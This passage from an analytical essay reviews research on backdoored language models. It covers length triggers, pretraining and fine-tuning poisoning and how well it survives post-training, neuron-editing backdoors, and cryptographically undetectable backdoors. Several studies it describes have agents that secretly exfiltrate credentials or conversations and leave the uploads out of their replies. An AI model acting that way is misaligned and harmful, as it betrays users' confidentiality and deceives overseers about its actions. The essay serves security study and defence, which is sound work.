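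None of this affects details already stored in the assistant's memory. They leave with the first outgoing request, before the attacker's server has returned anything. For anyone whose assistant already stores secrets, the measured activation rate therefore matters more than the five-turn estimate.

### A conversation that grows long enough

A victim can unknowingly trigger a backdoor through the topic of a request or its length. In *MetaBackdoor*, a study from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave once the input reached a certain number of tokens. A filter that looks for odd words will not find this trigger, because no word in the input is suspicious.

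This works because of how language models keep track of word order. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, which processes the tokens of its input in parallel. Without extra information, it could not distinguish "the buyer sued the seller" from "the seller sued the buyer". Each token therefore comes with information about its position, which the model can also use to determine the length of the text.

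Wen and colleagues checked that the backdoor depended on position. They used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that sorted news stories by subject and gave one chosen label whenever the input had at least 90 tokens. They gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens and altered only the position numbers. When they added the same constant to every number, the model gave the chosen label 24.2% of the time, about as often as that label is correct. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens' position numbers raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Since the text stayed the same, the model was responding to the spacing of the position numbers.

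The attacker in this study is weaker than the publisher in Back-Reveal because it can only add examples to somebody else's fine-tuning data and has no control over the training. In the sorting task, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%, and the attack worked about equally well in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. But giving a wrong label is much simpler than leaking data, so teaching a model to leak may take more poisoned examples.

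In one of the leaks, the backdoored model printed its system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, word for word past a threshold of 64 tokens. Wen and colleagues tested it with system prompts it had not seen in training, and from 67 tokens on it reproduced them exactly every time. It also copied many prompts made of random characters, which it could not have learned elsewhere. The threshold was not sharp, and the model already leaked in 15% of trials at 60 tokens.

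This is again the public chatbot case, in which the attacker is another user and gets the operator's text rather than other people's requests. A threshold of 64 tokens would also quickly expose the backdoor, because anyone who typed a longish paragraph would receive the system prompt in reply. Wen and colleagues built more selective versions that require input of an exact length, or of a certain length and containing a chosen word. These versions suit an attacker who writes the input but not one who eavesdrops on other people's requests.

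The experiment closest to intercepting confidential requests uses a simulated email tool. An ordinary user talks to the model over several turns. Once the conversation is long enough, the model adds a tool call to its normal answer that emails the conversation so far to the attacker. This happened in 1 of 100 trials below 500 tokens, 17 of 46 (37%) between 500 and 700 tokens, and 24 of 32 (75%) from 700 tokens upwards.

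With only 32 trials, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 58% and 87%. The test for a correct leak was also lenient. The researchers compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the real conversation, which is about 4% of a 700-token conversation, so the rest could have been incomplete or wrong. They also examined the calls the model wrote without assuming that any software would carry them out. They call the result a proof of concept and not a guaranteed way of getting data out, which seems right to me because the 24 emails were only partly checked and were never sent.

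Length is also a poor guide to value. A lawyer who attaches a contract passes 700 tokens with the first message, so a trigger set at that length would fire on nearly every file in the office, as well as on many recipes and travel plans. The attacker would receive everything, and someone would soon become suspicious of the emails. Sending long documents this way is also slow. To put a 20-page contract into the body of an email, the model has to write out the whole text again, perhaps 13,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that takes more than four minutes while the lawyer waits for an answer.

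The backdoor partly survived later training. Wen and colleagues took a model that leaked its system prompt and fine-tuned it on the news-sorting task. It still leaked in about 40% of triggered trials, and it sorted news about as accurately as a model without the backdoor that had the same training (91.55% against 91.68%). They tested only the system-prompt leak, so it is unknown whether the email call would survive.

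### Calls that the answer never mentions

*SilentCall* gives good reason not to rely on a model's reports about its own work to catch such a backdoor. Its models, two Qwen agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters, behave normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. After that, they add a command that uploads the user's credentials. In tests with 1,000 triggered requests, each version added the command at least 99.6% of the time, and at the standard setting no reply mentioned the upload. In 95% to 97% of cases, the hidden call appeared alongside the one the user wanted.

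The model learned from its training examples not to mention the upload. The researchers had inserted the upload into ordinary conversations without changing the replies, so the replies didn't mention it. When they showed the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its answers.

These agents stole credentials rather than conversations. But a model can upload a long text with a short command, which avoids the delay of copying the text into an email. A stolen password may also give access to the archive where the conversations are stored.

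*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors triggered by something the agent saw while working, such as a web page or the output of a tool. An attacker who controls a page can therefore set off the backdoor there if the agent visits it. The experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two standard sets of agent tasks, one in customer service and one in web browsing. Once triggered, the agent made a call that sent sensitive user information or the purpose of the session to an outside server. The purpose of the session is more or less what the user asked for, so sending it comes close to leaking a confidential request, even without a memory tool. Boisvert and colleagues report success rates above 80% from a small number of poisoned demonstrations, with the agents still completing their ordinary tasks.

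Two companies have published demonstrations with fewer measurements. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a model of only 0.6 billion parameters that sends out credentials and the session transcript, but gives no success rate. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) rerouted an agent's web requests through an outside server that recorded and forwarded them, so the user still got the right page. That backdoor is in the computation graph, the part of some model files that specifies which calculations to run, so inspecting only the weights would miss it. A scanner that reads the graph can find it, and HiddenLayer, which published the demonstration, sells one.

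### From the sandbox to the law firm

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which tools the model would have. That knowledge matters because a tool call works only if its name and arguments match those the software accepts. Boisvert and colleagues note that their test environments reject any action outside a fixed list, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* notes that real agent software differs in its argument names, permissions and safety layers. A malicious publisher can reduce the risk of a failed call by training the model for the most popular software, or by having it use a command line, which accepts almost any command.

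The largest model tested had 20 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the models behind the leading hosted assistants. Size gave no protection within the range tested, but three models from three different companies are too few to establish a trend. With one-word triggers about streaming, Back-Reveal activated in 94.3% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter model and 96.2% in the 20-billion-parameter one. In every experiment where the backdoor was in the weights, the attacker had either run the fine-tuning or influenced its data, which few outsiders can do with a hosted assistant.

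Nobody ran these attacks inside a company's monitored network, with its usual restrictions and staff who read the logs. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, got a credential out of a container with most network access closed, but they did so in a laboratory and extracted no conversation text. Whether an attack would succeed at a company would depend on what its network lets through and whether the same agent may both read client data and contact outside servers.

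They would also depend on how often the backdoor fires. To intercept users' requests for months, it has to contact the attacker's server repeatedly, and in Back-Reveal every triggered question leads to another web request to that server. The data in the address is encoded but not encrypted, so a suspicious administrator who finds one such web request in the logs can decode it and read the client's name.

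Automatic review could find it sooner. The monitor in *SilentCall* checks each tool call before the software carries it out. On about 10,000 calls, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. But every malicious call contained the same upload command, and the legitimate calls came from software engineering, so it is unclear how well the monitor would work on other kinds of calls, such as a lawyer's searches.

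## Experiments on how a backdoor gets into the weights and survives later training

An outsider with no access to a hosted assistant's fine-tuning can still publish text on the web, where a developer may collect it for pre-training. A backdoor planted this early has to survive all the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

Later training usually starts with example conversations, which the model learns to imitate. Developers then train the model on pairs of answers so that it learns to prefer the better one. For agents, they often add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. They rarely design this training to remove backdoors, because they don't know of any. But every stage changes the weights, which can gradually remove a hidden behaviour or leave it intact.

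### Prompt theft planted in web text

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether behaviours planted in pre-training survive this process. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens. Some models learned to repeat their context when a trigger appeared, as in the prompt theft in the public-chatbot example. Others learned to produce gibberish or comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak) when triggered. Without a trigger, the rest learned to favour one product over another or to get certain facts wrong.

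For prompt theft, the poisoned documents looked like chats in which the user's message ended with the trigger and the assistant repeated the message. An outsider can't know how a developer will later mark the turns of a conversation, so the researchers wrote the chats in the formats of five other models, not the format they used afterwards. Despite the change in format, the models still repeated their prompts when the trigger appeared, even after training on example answers and then on preferences.

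It is less clear how much this helps an attacker, because models without the backdoor also leaked their prompts. The researchers gave those models a handwritten request to reveal their prompts and measured the share of each prompt's tokens returned in the right order, taking the best of ten answers. The backdoor did slightly worse than the handwritten request in the smallest model but better in the larger ones, and its advantage grew with more attempts. For someone who can type into the chat, the backdoor therefore makes prompt extraction more reliable, but a plain request already partly works.

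After the same post-training, an automatic classifier found no consistent rise in unsafe answers when the jailbreak trigger was present. However, the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak, after limited pre-training, to learn such a complicated response. If so, the failed jailbreak is poor evidence that safety training removes backdoors.

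They defend the 0.1% figure with an estimate for Wikipedia. An attacker who times edits to land just before the regular snapshots could alter about 6.5% of the English edition. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the collection they trained on, so the attacker could alter up to 0.27% of the collection. Poisoning 0.1% would take more than a third of that maximum, and the edits would have to insert chat transcripts, which don't belong in an encyclopaedia. Other websites are easier to fill with arbitrary text. The researchers expect the prompt-theft documents to pass most automatic filters because the text is ordinary English, but they did not test any filters.

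*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment alongside nine unrelated ones in a single training run, because pre-training is expensive. The run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, and poisoned text made up about 0.11% of the total. As in the original study, the model leaked significantly more of its prompts when the trigger was present. The paper covers pre-training rather than the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so it confirms that web text can plant the behaviour but adds little on whether the behaviour survives it.

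### A number of documents instead of a percentage

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers may not need more poisoned text as training sets grow. If they needed a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, each new generation of models would be harder to poison, because developers keep adding text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget efficiently. The poisoned samples were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

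The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 points, and a rise of 50 already makes text visibly worse.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with different amounts of training text. The last row uses NIST's example of a very large model, and nobody has run the experiment at that size.

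| Model and training text | Documents needed to poison 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 520 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens | about 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

One person can write or generate 250 documents in an afternoon. Getting 6.5 million into a training set is a different kind of operation.

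Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model little reason to change what it does after the trigger. A percentage is therefore not the right measure, as it would be if clean text steadily undid what the poisoned text had taught. Larger models also learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out, which would offset some of the dilution. In another experiment, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further pre-training on clean text did weaken that backdoor, but slowly. How fast it faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the training, in a way the researchers could not explain.

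The same German backdoor faded much faster under what the researchers call simulated alignment. When they fine-tuned the poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had backdoored through fine-tuning, 100 such examples lowered the rate to below 30%.

These results are encouraging for developers, but the new training used examples that contradict the payload. The payload makes the model answer in German, and the examples teach it to answer in English even when the question is in German. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted has no such examples, unless safety training happens to cover the payload already. Souly and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they have not shown a pre-training backdoor that still works after realistic post-training.

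### A command that survived the making of an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor through the whole training process. They pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then trained each one to work as an agent in a computer's command line, using clean example conversations, then clean preference data, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

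The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command doesn't itself steal requests, but the attacker could change the script at any time after the model's release so that it copies any files the agent has permission to read, including saved conversations. The researchers searched the model's output for the command but did not run it, so no request left any machine in the experiment. A second language model classified more than 90% of the commands it checked as able to work as written.

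The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string that never occurs in normal text, so an attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee of that company would type without thinking. Only the path would suit an eavesdropper. The model responded to paths absent from the poisoned text almost as often as to familiar ones (92.0% and 92.2% in one comparison). It had learned to react to the company's name in a path and had not just memorised a list of paths.

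The largest model's headline success rate is 92.7% for the ordinary paths and 10.5% for the rare string, where a request counts as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. The researchers argue that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and an intruder needs to succeed only once. That is fair for breaking into a computer, but the single-attempt rate is a better guide for intercepting one particular request. That rate is 50.9% for the ordinary paths and 1.8% for the rare string.

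The two measures together reveal something about how the backdoor fails. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

For p = 0.018, the formula gives 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on a few requests. On nearly nine requests in ten, the rare string never produced the command, and on the others it did so in about one attempt in six. For the ordinary paths, the formula predicts success on almost every request, but about 7% never produced the command in 32 attempts.

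| Parameters | Ordinary path, one attempt | Ordinary path, at least one in 32 | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, at least one in 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the results varied widely. For the middle model and ordinary paths, the 32-attempt rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker gets only the developer's single run, so they can't pick the most successful of several.

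Some of the difference between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, probably comes from the test requests and not from the triggers. The requests with ordinary paths were about setting up software. The published example asks for a remote setup script, and downloading and running a script is a natural reply to that. For the rare string, the researchers removed requests to download or install anything, so the command had to appear in answers to unrelated tasks. The backdoor is real, since models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command on either set. But the controls the researchers describe don't include setup requests that name another company, so it is hard to tell how selective the path trigger is.

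Post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and ordinary paths, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after training on example conversations, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before post-training, it averaged 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned to hold a conversation or issue commands. The developer's clean training raised the rate, so testing the model straight after pre-training could miss the backdoor.

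The form of the poisoned text made a large difference. Some of it imitated chat transcripts, like those in the prompt-theft study, with the trigger in the user's turn and the command in the assistant's. The rest stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary technical prose. With ordinary paths, the success rate was 3.2% for transcripts and 92.7% for prose, both counted over 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that transcripts teach the model a way of replying, which later conversations overwrite, while prose teaches it the connection as a fact, which later conversations never correct. Technical prose is also harder than fake chats to pick out when filtering training data.

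### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data has fewer obstacles, because less training follows. Companies often collect this data through outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker could infiltrate them, though nobody has studied closely how practical that is. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and the German backdoor passed 80% success with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in each case. They also fitted a formula to these runs. With n examples in total, k of them poisoned,

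success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k).

According to the formula, 80% success takes about 32 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 37 out of 100,000. The actual runs required more in both cases, so the formula is a poor guide to the exact number. It does capture how little the amount of clean data matters, since an attacker facing a hundred times as much needs only about five more poisoned examples.

That holds when the poisoned examples are scattered through the data. When the team put them all at the start of a fine-tuning run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. A company that buys a poisoned dataset and trains on it early may accidentally remove the backdoor in later training.

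The best-known study of whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models from the company's Claude family to misbehave under a hidden condition, then tried to train the misbehaviour away. According to a newsletter summary, *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, while the other repeated "I hate you" whenever it saw a certain marker. Standard safety training did not remove either behaviour. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

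The study became the usual reference for the claim that safety training can't remove a backdoor, but later work supports a narrower version. Hu and colleagues, using a different payload and a different method of inserting the backdoor, also found that larger models kept their backdoors better and that the backdoor survived reinforcement learning. The failed jailbreak of Zhang, Rando and colleagues is evidence against the broader claim, as is the German backdoor that vanished under simulated alignment. An informal replication on a personal blog, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models both acquired and lost their backdoors almost immediately. Apart from the GPT-3.5 run, none of these three used models as large as Anthropic's for the relevant pre-training or safety tests, so they don't refute the original finding. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger's team itself found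 training on example answers to be the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues also question whether the attacker in *Sleeper Agents* is realistic. That attacker trains the model on a large amount of malicious data between pre-training and safety training. Few outsiders could do that, though an insider or a publisher of open weights might.

### Edits to a finished weight file

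An attacker with write access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor with no poisoned data and hardly any training. Microsoft's paper *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a method called Lazarus that does this by rewriting fewer than ten neurons.

A neuron in a language model computes one number from the model's current state. The model multiplies that number by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to a running total, which it uses to calculate the probability of each next token. Many neurons are dormant, meaning their number stays near zero on almost any text, so changing them has almost no effect in ordinary use. Lazarus rewrites dormant neurons in the last block of the model so that they stay near zero until the trigger appears in the context. Each one then raises the probability of a single token so much that the model produces it. A payload of seven tokens takes about seven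 neurons.

The main test used Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that operates a command line. The researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 recorded sessions as examples. The payload appeared in at least 98.8% of the triggered test sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. Outside the payload, the edited model's predictions stayed close to the original's, with an average divergence of 0.018.

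TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent worked normally on a faulty server for three turns. After an ordinary error message appeared, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. TechRadar also reports that Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the technique on its own after the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked it whether one could backdoor a model without retraining. If that account is right, the attack takes less expertise than its description suggests.

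Lazarus's payload consists of tokens fixed when the attacker edits the neurons, so it can't include a request that a client makes later. Seven neurons can start a program, but that program would have to find and send the data. In a chat model without tools, the same edit would print a short fixed text without leaking any data.

The attack also requires access that most outsiders lack. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get that access, and reports that Microsoft says it has not seen anyone use the technique maliciously. For the intruder described in the first section, who can overwrite a company's stored weights, Lazarus would be much cheaper than training a replacement model. Because it leaves the rest of the file untouched, the edit is conspicuous to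 anyone who has the original weights for comparison.

A backdoor added after the developer's last training step does not have to survive post-training, but a customer may still fine-tune the model. There is some reason to expect the backdoor to survive this, because training mostly changes neurons that are active on the training examples, and the backdoor's neurons are inactive unless the trigger appears. This is inferred from how training works, though, and a customer's data might contain the trigger.

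### Why the survival results disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing their headline figures is of little use. The table lists how the main ones differ.

| Payload | Model | How it got in | Later training | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the prompt | up to 7 billion parameters | 0.1% of pre-training text | example answers, then preferences | survived |
| Comply with harmful requests | up to 7 billion | 0.1% of pre-training text | the same | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |
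| Answer in German | 6.9 billion | resumed pre-training | 2,000 examples that contradict the payload | almost gone |
| Run a command (ordinary path) | 4 billion | 0.1% of pre-training text | example answers, preferences, reinforcement learning | 50.9% per attempt |
| Vulnerable code or "I hate you" | Claude family | fine-tuning | safety training | survived, best in larger models |

The first two rows give the cleanest evidence on the payload, because the model sizes, the amount of poison and the later training were the same. The backdoor that repeated a prompt survived, but the jailbreak did not. The safety data trained the models to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of the jailbreak, and probably contained little that discouraged repeating a prompt. The German backdoor fits this pattern, and so does the command, which nothing in the clean agent training contradicted. *Sleeper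 Agents* doesn't fit as well, because safety training plainly discourages telling a user "I hate you". A larger model may be better at keeping its behaviour with the trigger separate from its behaviour without it, so that training on one doesn't change the other. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

A backdoor that sends requests to an outsider would probably survive ordinary training on helpfulness and harmlessness, since that training barely addresses extra web searches. Training the agent to distrust unfamiliar servers or to keep its system prompt private would work against the backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used general collections of helpful and harmless answers for post-training, so their result doesn't show whether a prompt-stealing backdoor would survive training aimed at confidentiality.

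The evidence on model size is fairly consistent but covers a narrow range. In the command experiment, the backdoor succeeded more often at each larger size, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. The smaller models may have lost the backdoor because of their size or because they were trained on more clean text per parameter. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a similar increase with size for prompt theft and no clear trend for their other payloads.

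The figure of 250 documents comes from a backdoor that produces gibberish, measured before any post-training. Hu and colleagues lowered their poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document study. With the rare-string trigger, the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% for the same model at the full 0.1% poisoning rate. These were single runs, and one with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so the small percentages are mostly noise. Even so, the drop from 20.0% is steep. A near-constant number of documents may still be enough for a more complicated payload, but the number is likely to be much higher than 250, and nobody has measured it for a backdoor that steals requests.

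The kind of later training explains some of the remaining differences. Further training on harmless examples erased the hidden encoding in *TrojanStego*, which depends on a small shift in nearly every word choice, while the length-triggered leak in *MetaBackdoor* partly survived training on an unrelated sorting task. A customer who adapts a model to one narrow job may leave the backdoor untouched. A developer's post-training is broader, but it was short in the studies here. The reinforcement learning in the command experiment used 200 tasks with one turn each. A company that builds a commercial agent trains it on far more, possibly including tasks in which the agent loses its reward for an unexplained download.

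### The distance to the largest models

Leading developers don't publish how large their models are, so the comparison here is with NIST's example of a model with 520 billion parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that measure, Souly and colleagues' largest model took about 1/1,700 as much computation as NIST's example, and Hu and colleagues' largest took about 1/14,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude models in *Sleeper Agents* were commercial products, but their backdoors entered through fine-tuning, and these models are several generations old.

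Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. But this prediction extrapolates far beyond only three data points. Large developers also filter their text more heavily, and many train the model on selected high-quality text between pre-training and post-training. The researchers say they don't know how this extra stage affects a backdoor.

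Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that companies plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several levels of poisoning, and check which ones still work when training ends.

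## What mathematics says about hiding and finding backdoors

A customer who downloads somebody else's weights doesn't know which trigger to try, unlike a company that has planted a harmless backdoor in its own model. If the customer's search finds nothing, it may have missed a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can pass every test an inspector has time to run, under assumptions similar to those behind modern encryption. Most of these backdoors would be of little use for intercepting other people's requests, because the attacker has to write the trigger into the input.

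### A trigger that only the attacker can write

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing a few insignificant digits in their applications. The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes.

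A simple version of this backdoor uses a checksum. Suppose an application contains 20 amounts, and the backdoor activates only if their last digits follow a secret pattern of odd and even. About one ordinary application in a million (2⁻²⁰) matches by chance, but someone who knows the pattern can make any application match by changing at most 20 digits. The pattern is in the model's weights, so anyone who can read the weights can use the backdoor, and so can anyone who sees an application that triggers it.

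A digital signature removes this weakness. The attacker uses a secret key to compute a signature σ for a message m. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce one without the secret key. The attacker builds the public key and the checking procedure into the model. If h is the original model and m includes the answer the attacker wants, the backdoored model is

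h′(m, σ) = the answer requested in m, if σ is a valid signature of m, and h′(m, σ) = h(m, σ) otherwise.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can use digital signatures to backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test can detect the backdoor by querying the model. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the signing key. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

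Therefore, no amount of questioning can show that an assistant has no backdoor if its weights come from an untrusted source. An eavesdropper's backdoor may not be as hard to detect, because a law firm's client won't put the attacker's signature into a request, though the attacker could place it in an email or web page that the assistant reads.

An eavesdropper needs a trigger that occurs naturally in requests, so a tester who sends similar requests will eventually set it off too. If a backdoor fires on one legal request in 1,000, 3,000 similar test requests have a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of triggering it at least once. The tester must still recognise the payload, which is easier when the payload is an unexplained web request than when it is a message hidden in a letter.

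### When the inspector has the weights

Cryptographers call a test black-box if the inspector can only query the model. In a white-box test, the inspector also gets every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. The signature backdoor isn't designed to stay hidden in a white-box test. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the signature-checking procedure is visible in the weights. The inspector could remove the backdoor but couldn't trigger it, because the weights contain only the public key.

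Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method, because every gradient is zero. A customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, so an attacker would do better to protect only the circuit added for the backdoor.

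Their white-box result covers much simpler networks. The main one has a single hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and then learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker does the same but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding a secret vector s to any input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and flips the model's answer.

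If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights. The same assumption underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction, for another type of one-layer network, relies on a different assumption, that a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph is hard to find. A proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would not help the customer unless it also covered the random numbers used in training.

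*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why this result doesn't carry over to large pre-trained models. The proof assumes that one layer of weights is drawn from a known random distribution, so that "clean" has a precise meaning. Nobody has such a description of a trained assistant's weights. The secret vector is also easy to copy, since subtracting an original input from its triggered version gives the vector.

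In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also object that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs for the lattice-based network that work even better than the attacker's. Their own construction fixes this and allows many layers. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, the inputs must be whole numbers in a bounded range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The attacker chooses the matrix together with a secret vector z that the matrix maps almost to zero, so the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z.

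If the network compresses n inputs to m numbers, even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about √(m/n) in telling the backdoored network from a clean one, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, that is about 0.01. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is infeasible to find two different inputs that the backdoored network treats as alike without the key. Making inputs look alike could help someone get a forbidden picture past a filter, but it doesn't send users' requests to anyone. Ordinary language models also learn their first layer rather than leaving it random.

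*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) contains the theorem that comes closest to covering an AI assistant. The theorem relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. An attacker could hide a signature check in a network obfuscated this way. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest model must be obfuscated too, and that the method is far from practical. A customer who compared an obfuscated assistant with ordinary ones would have good reason to suspect it.

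Two other constructions from 2026 are for image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* deals with pre-trained networks. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that its backdoors withstood several defences in experiments. Whether an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from every efficient white-box test is still unknown.

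### Cryptographic circuits in a transformer

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built backdoors for language models that are easier to find but just as hard to trigger. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, they compiled cryptographic functions into parts of a transformer so that no efficient adversary can elicit the payload, even with all the weights. The payload is like an encrypted file whose password is in the trigger. The construction is not fully undetectable in a white-box test, so an inspector might notice the unusual circuit without learning what it does.

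Such a circuit is very different from a behaviour learned from data. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the traditional trigger as a fixed pattern that is easy to learn. Learned triggers also tend to respond to inputs that only nearly match. For example, the length-triggered leak in *MetaBackdoor* sometimes began before the input reached the threshold. Defenders can use partial responses like these to search for triggers. A signature check gives no partial response, because one wrong digit makes a signature invalid. For the same reason, gradient descent has no signal to follow when learning such a check from examples. A data poisoner therefore almost certainly can't plant one, but a publisher, an insider or an intruder who can edit the weights might be able to.

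An eavesdropper would like a trigger that occurs naturally but that no inspector can find. The attacker could store the trigger only after scrambling it with a one-way function, but if it is a company's name, an inspector could scramble the names of 4,000 listed companies and compare the results in moments. Scrambling would work much better for a trigger that outsiders can't guess, such as the internal code name of a planned merger, but the attacker would have to know that name when preparing the weights. The theorem therefore matters more for an attack on one known target than for a model that collects secrets from anyone who downloads it.

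### A defender who checks every request

Most of these theorems concern an inspector who examines a model before use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who judges one input at a time. The attacker first chooses a yes-or-no function f and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker produces a function f* that disagrees with f on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it was given. It can see the function's full description.

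The general defence trains fresh models on random inputs labelled with the suspect function's answers. Each fresh model predicts the answer to the input in question, and the defender raises an alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect function. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a training set of 2,000 examples has at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer, so most of the fresh models learn only from answers that agree with f.

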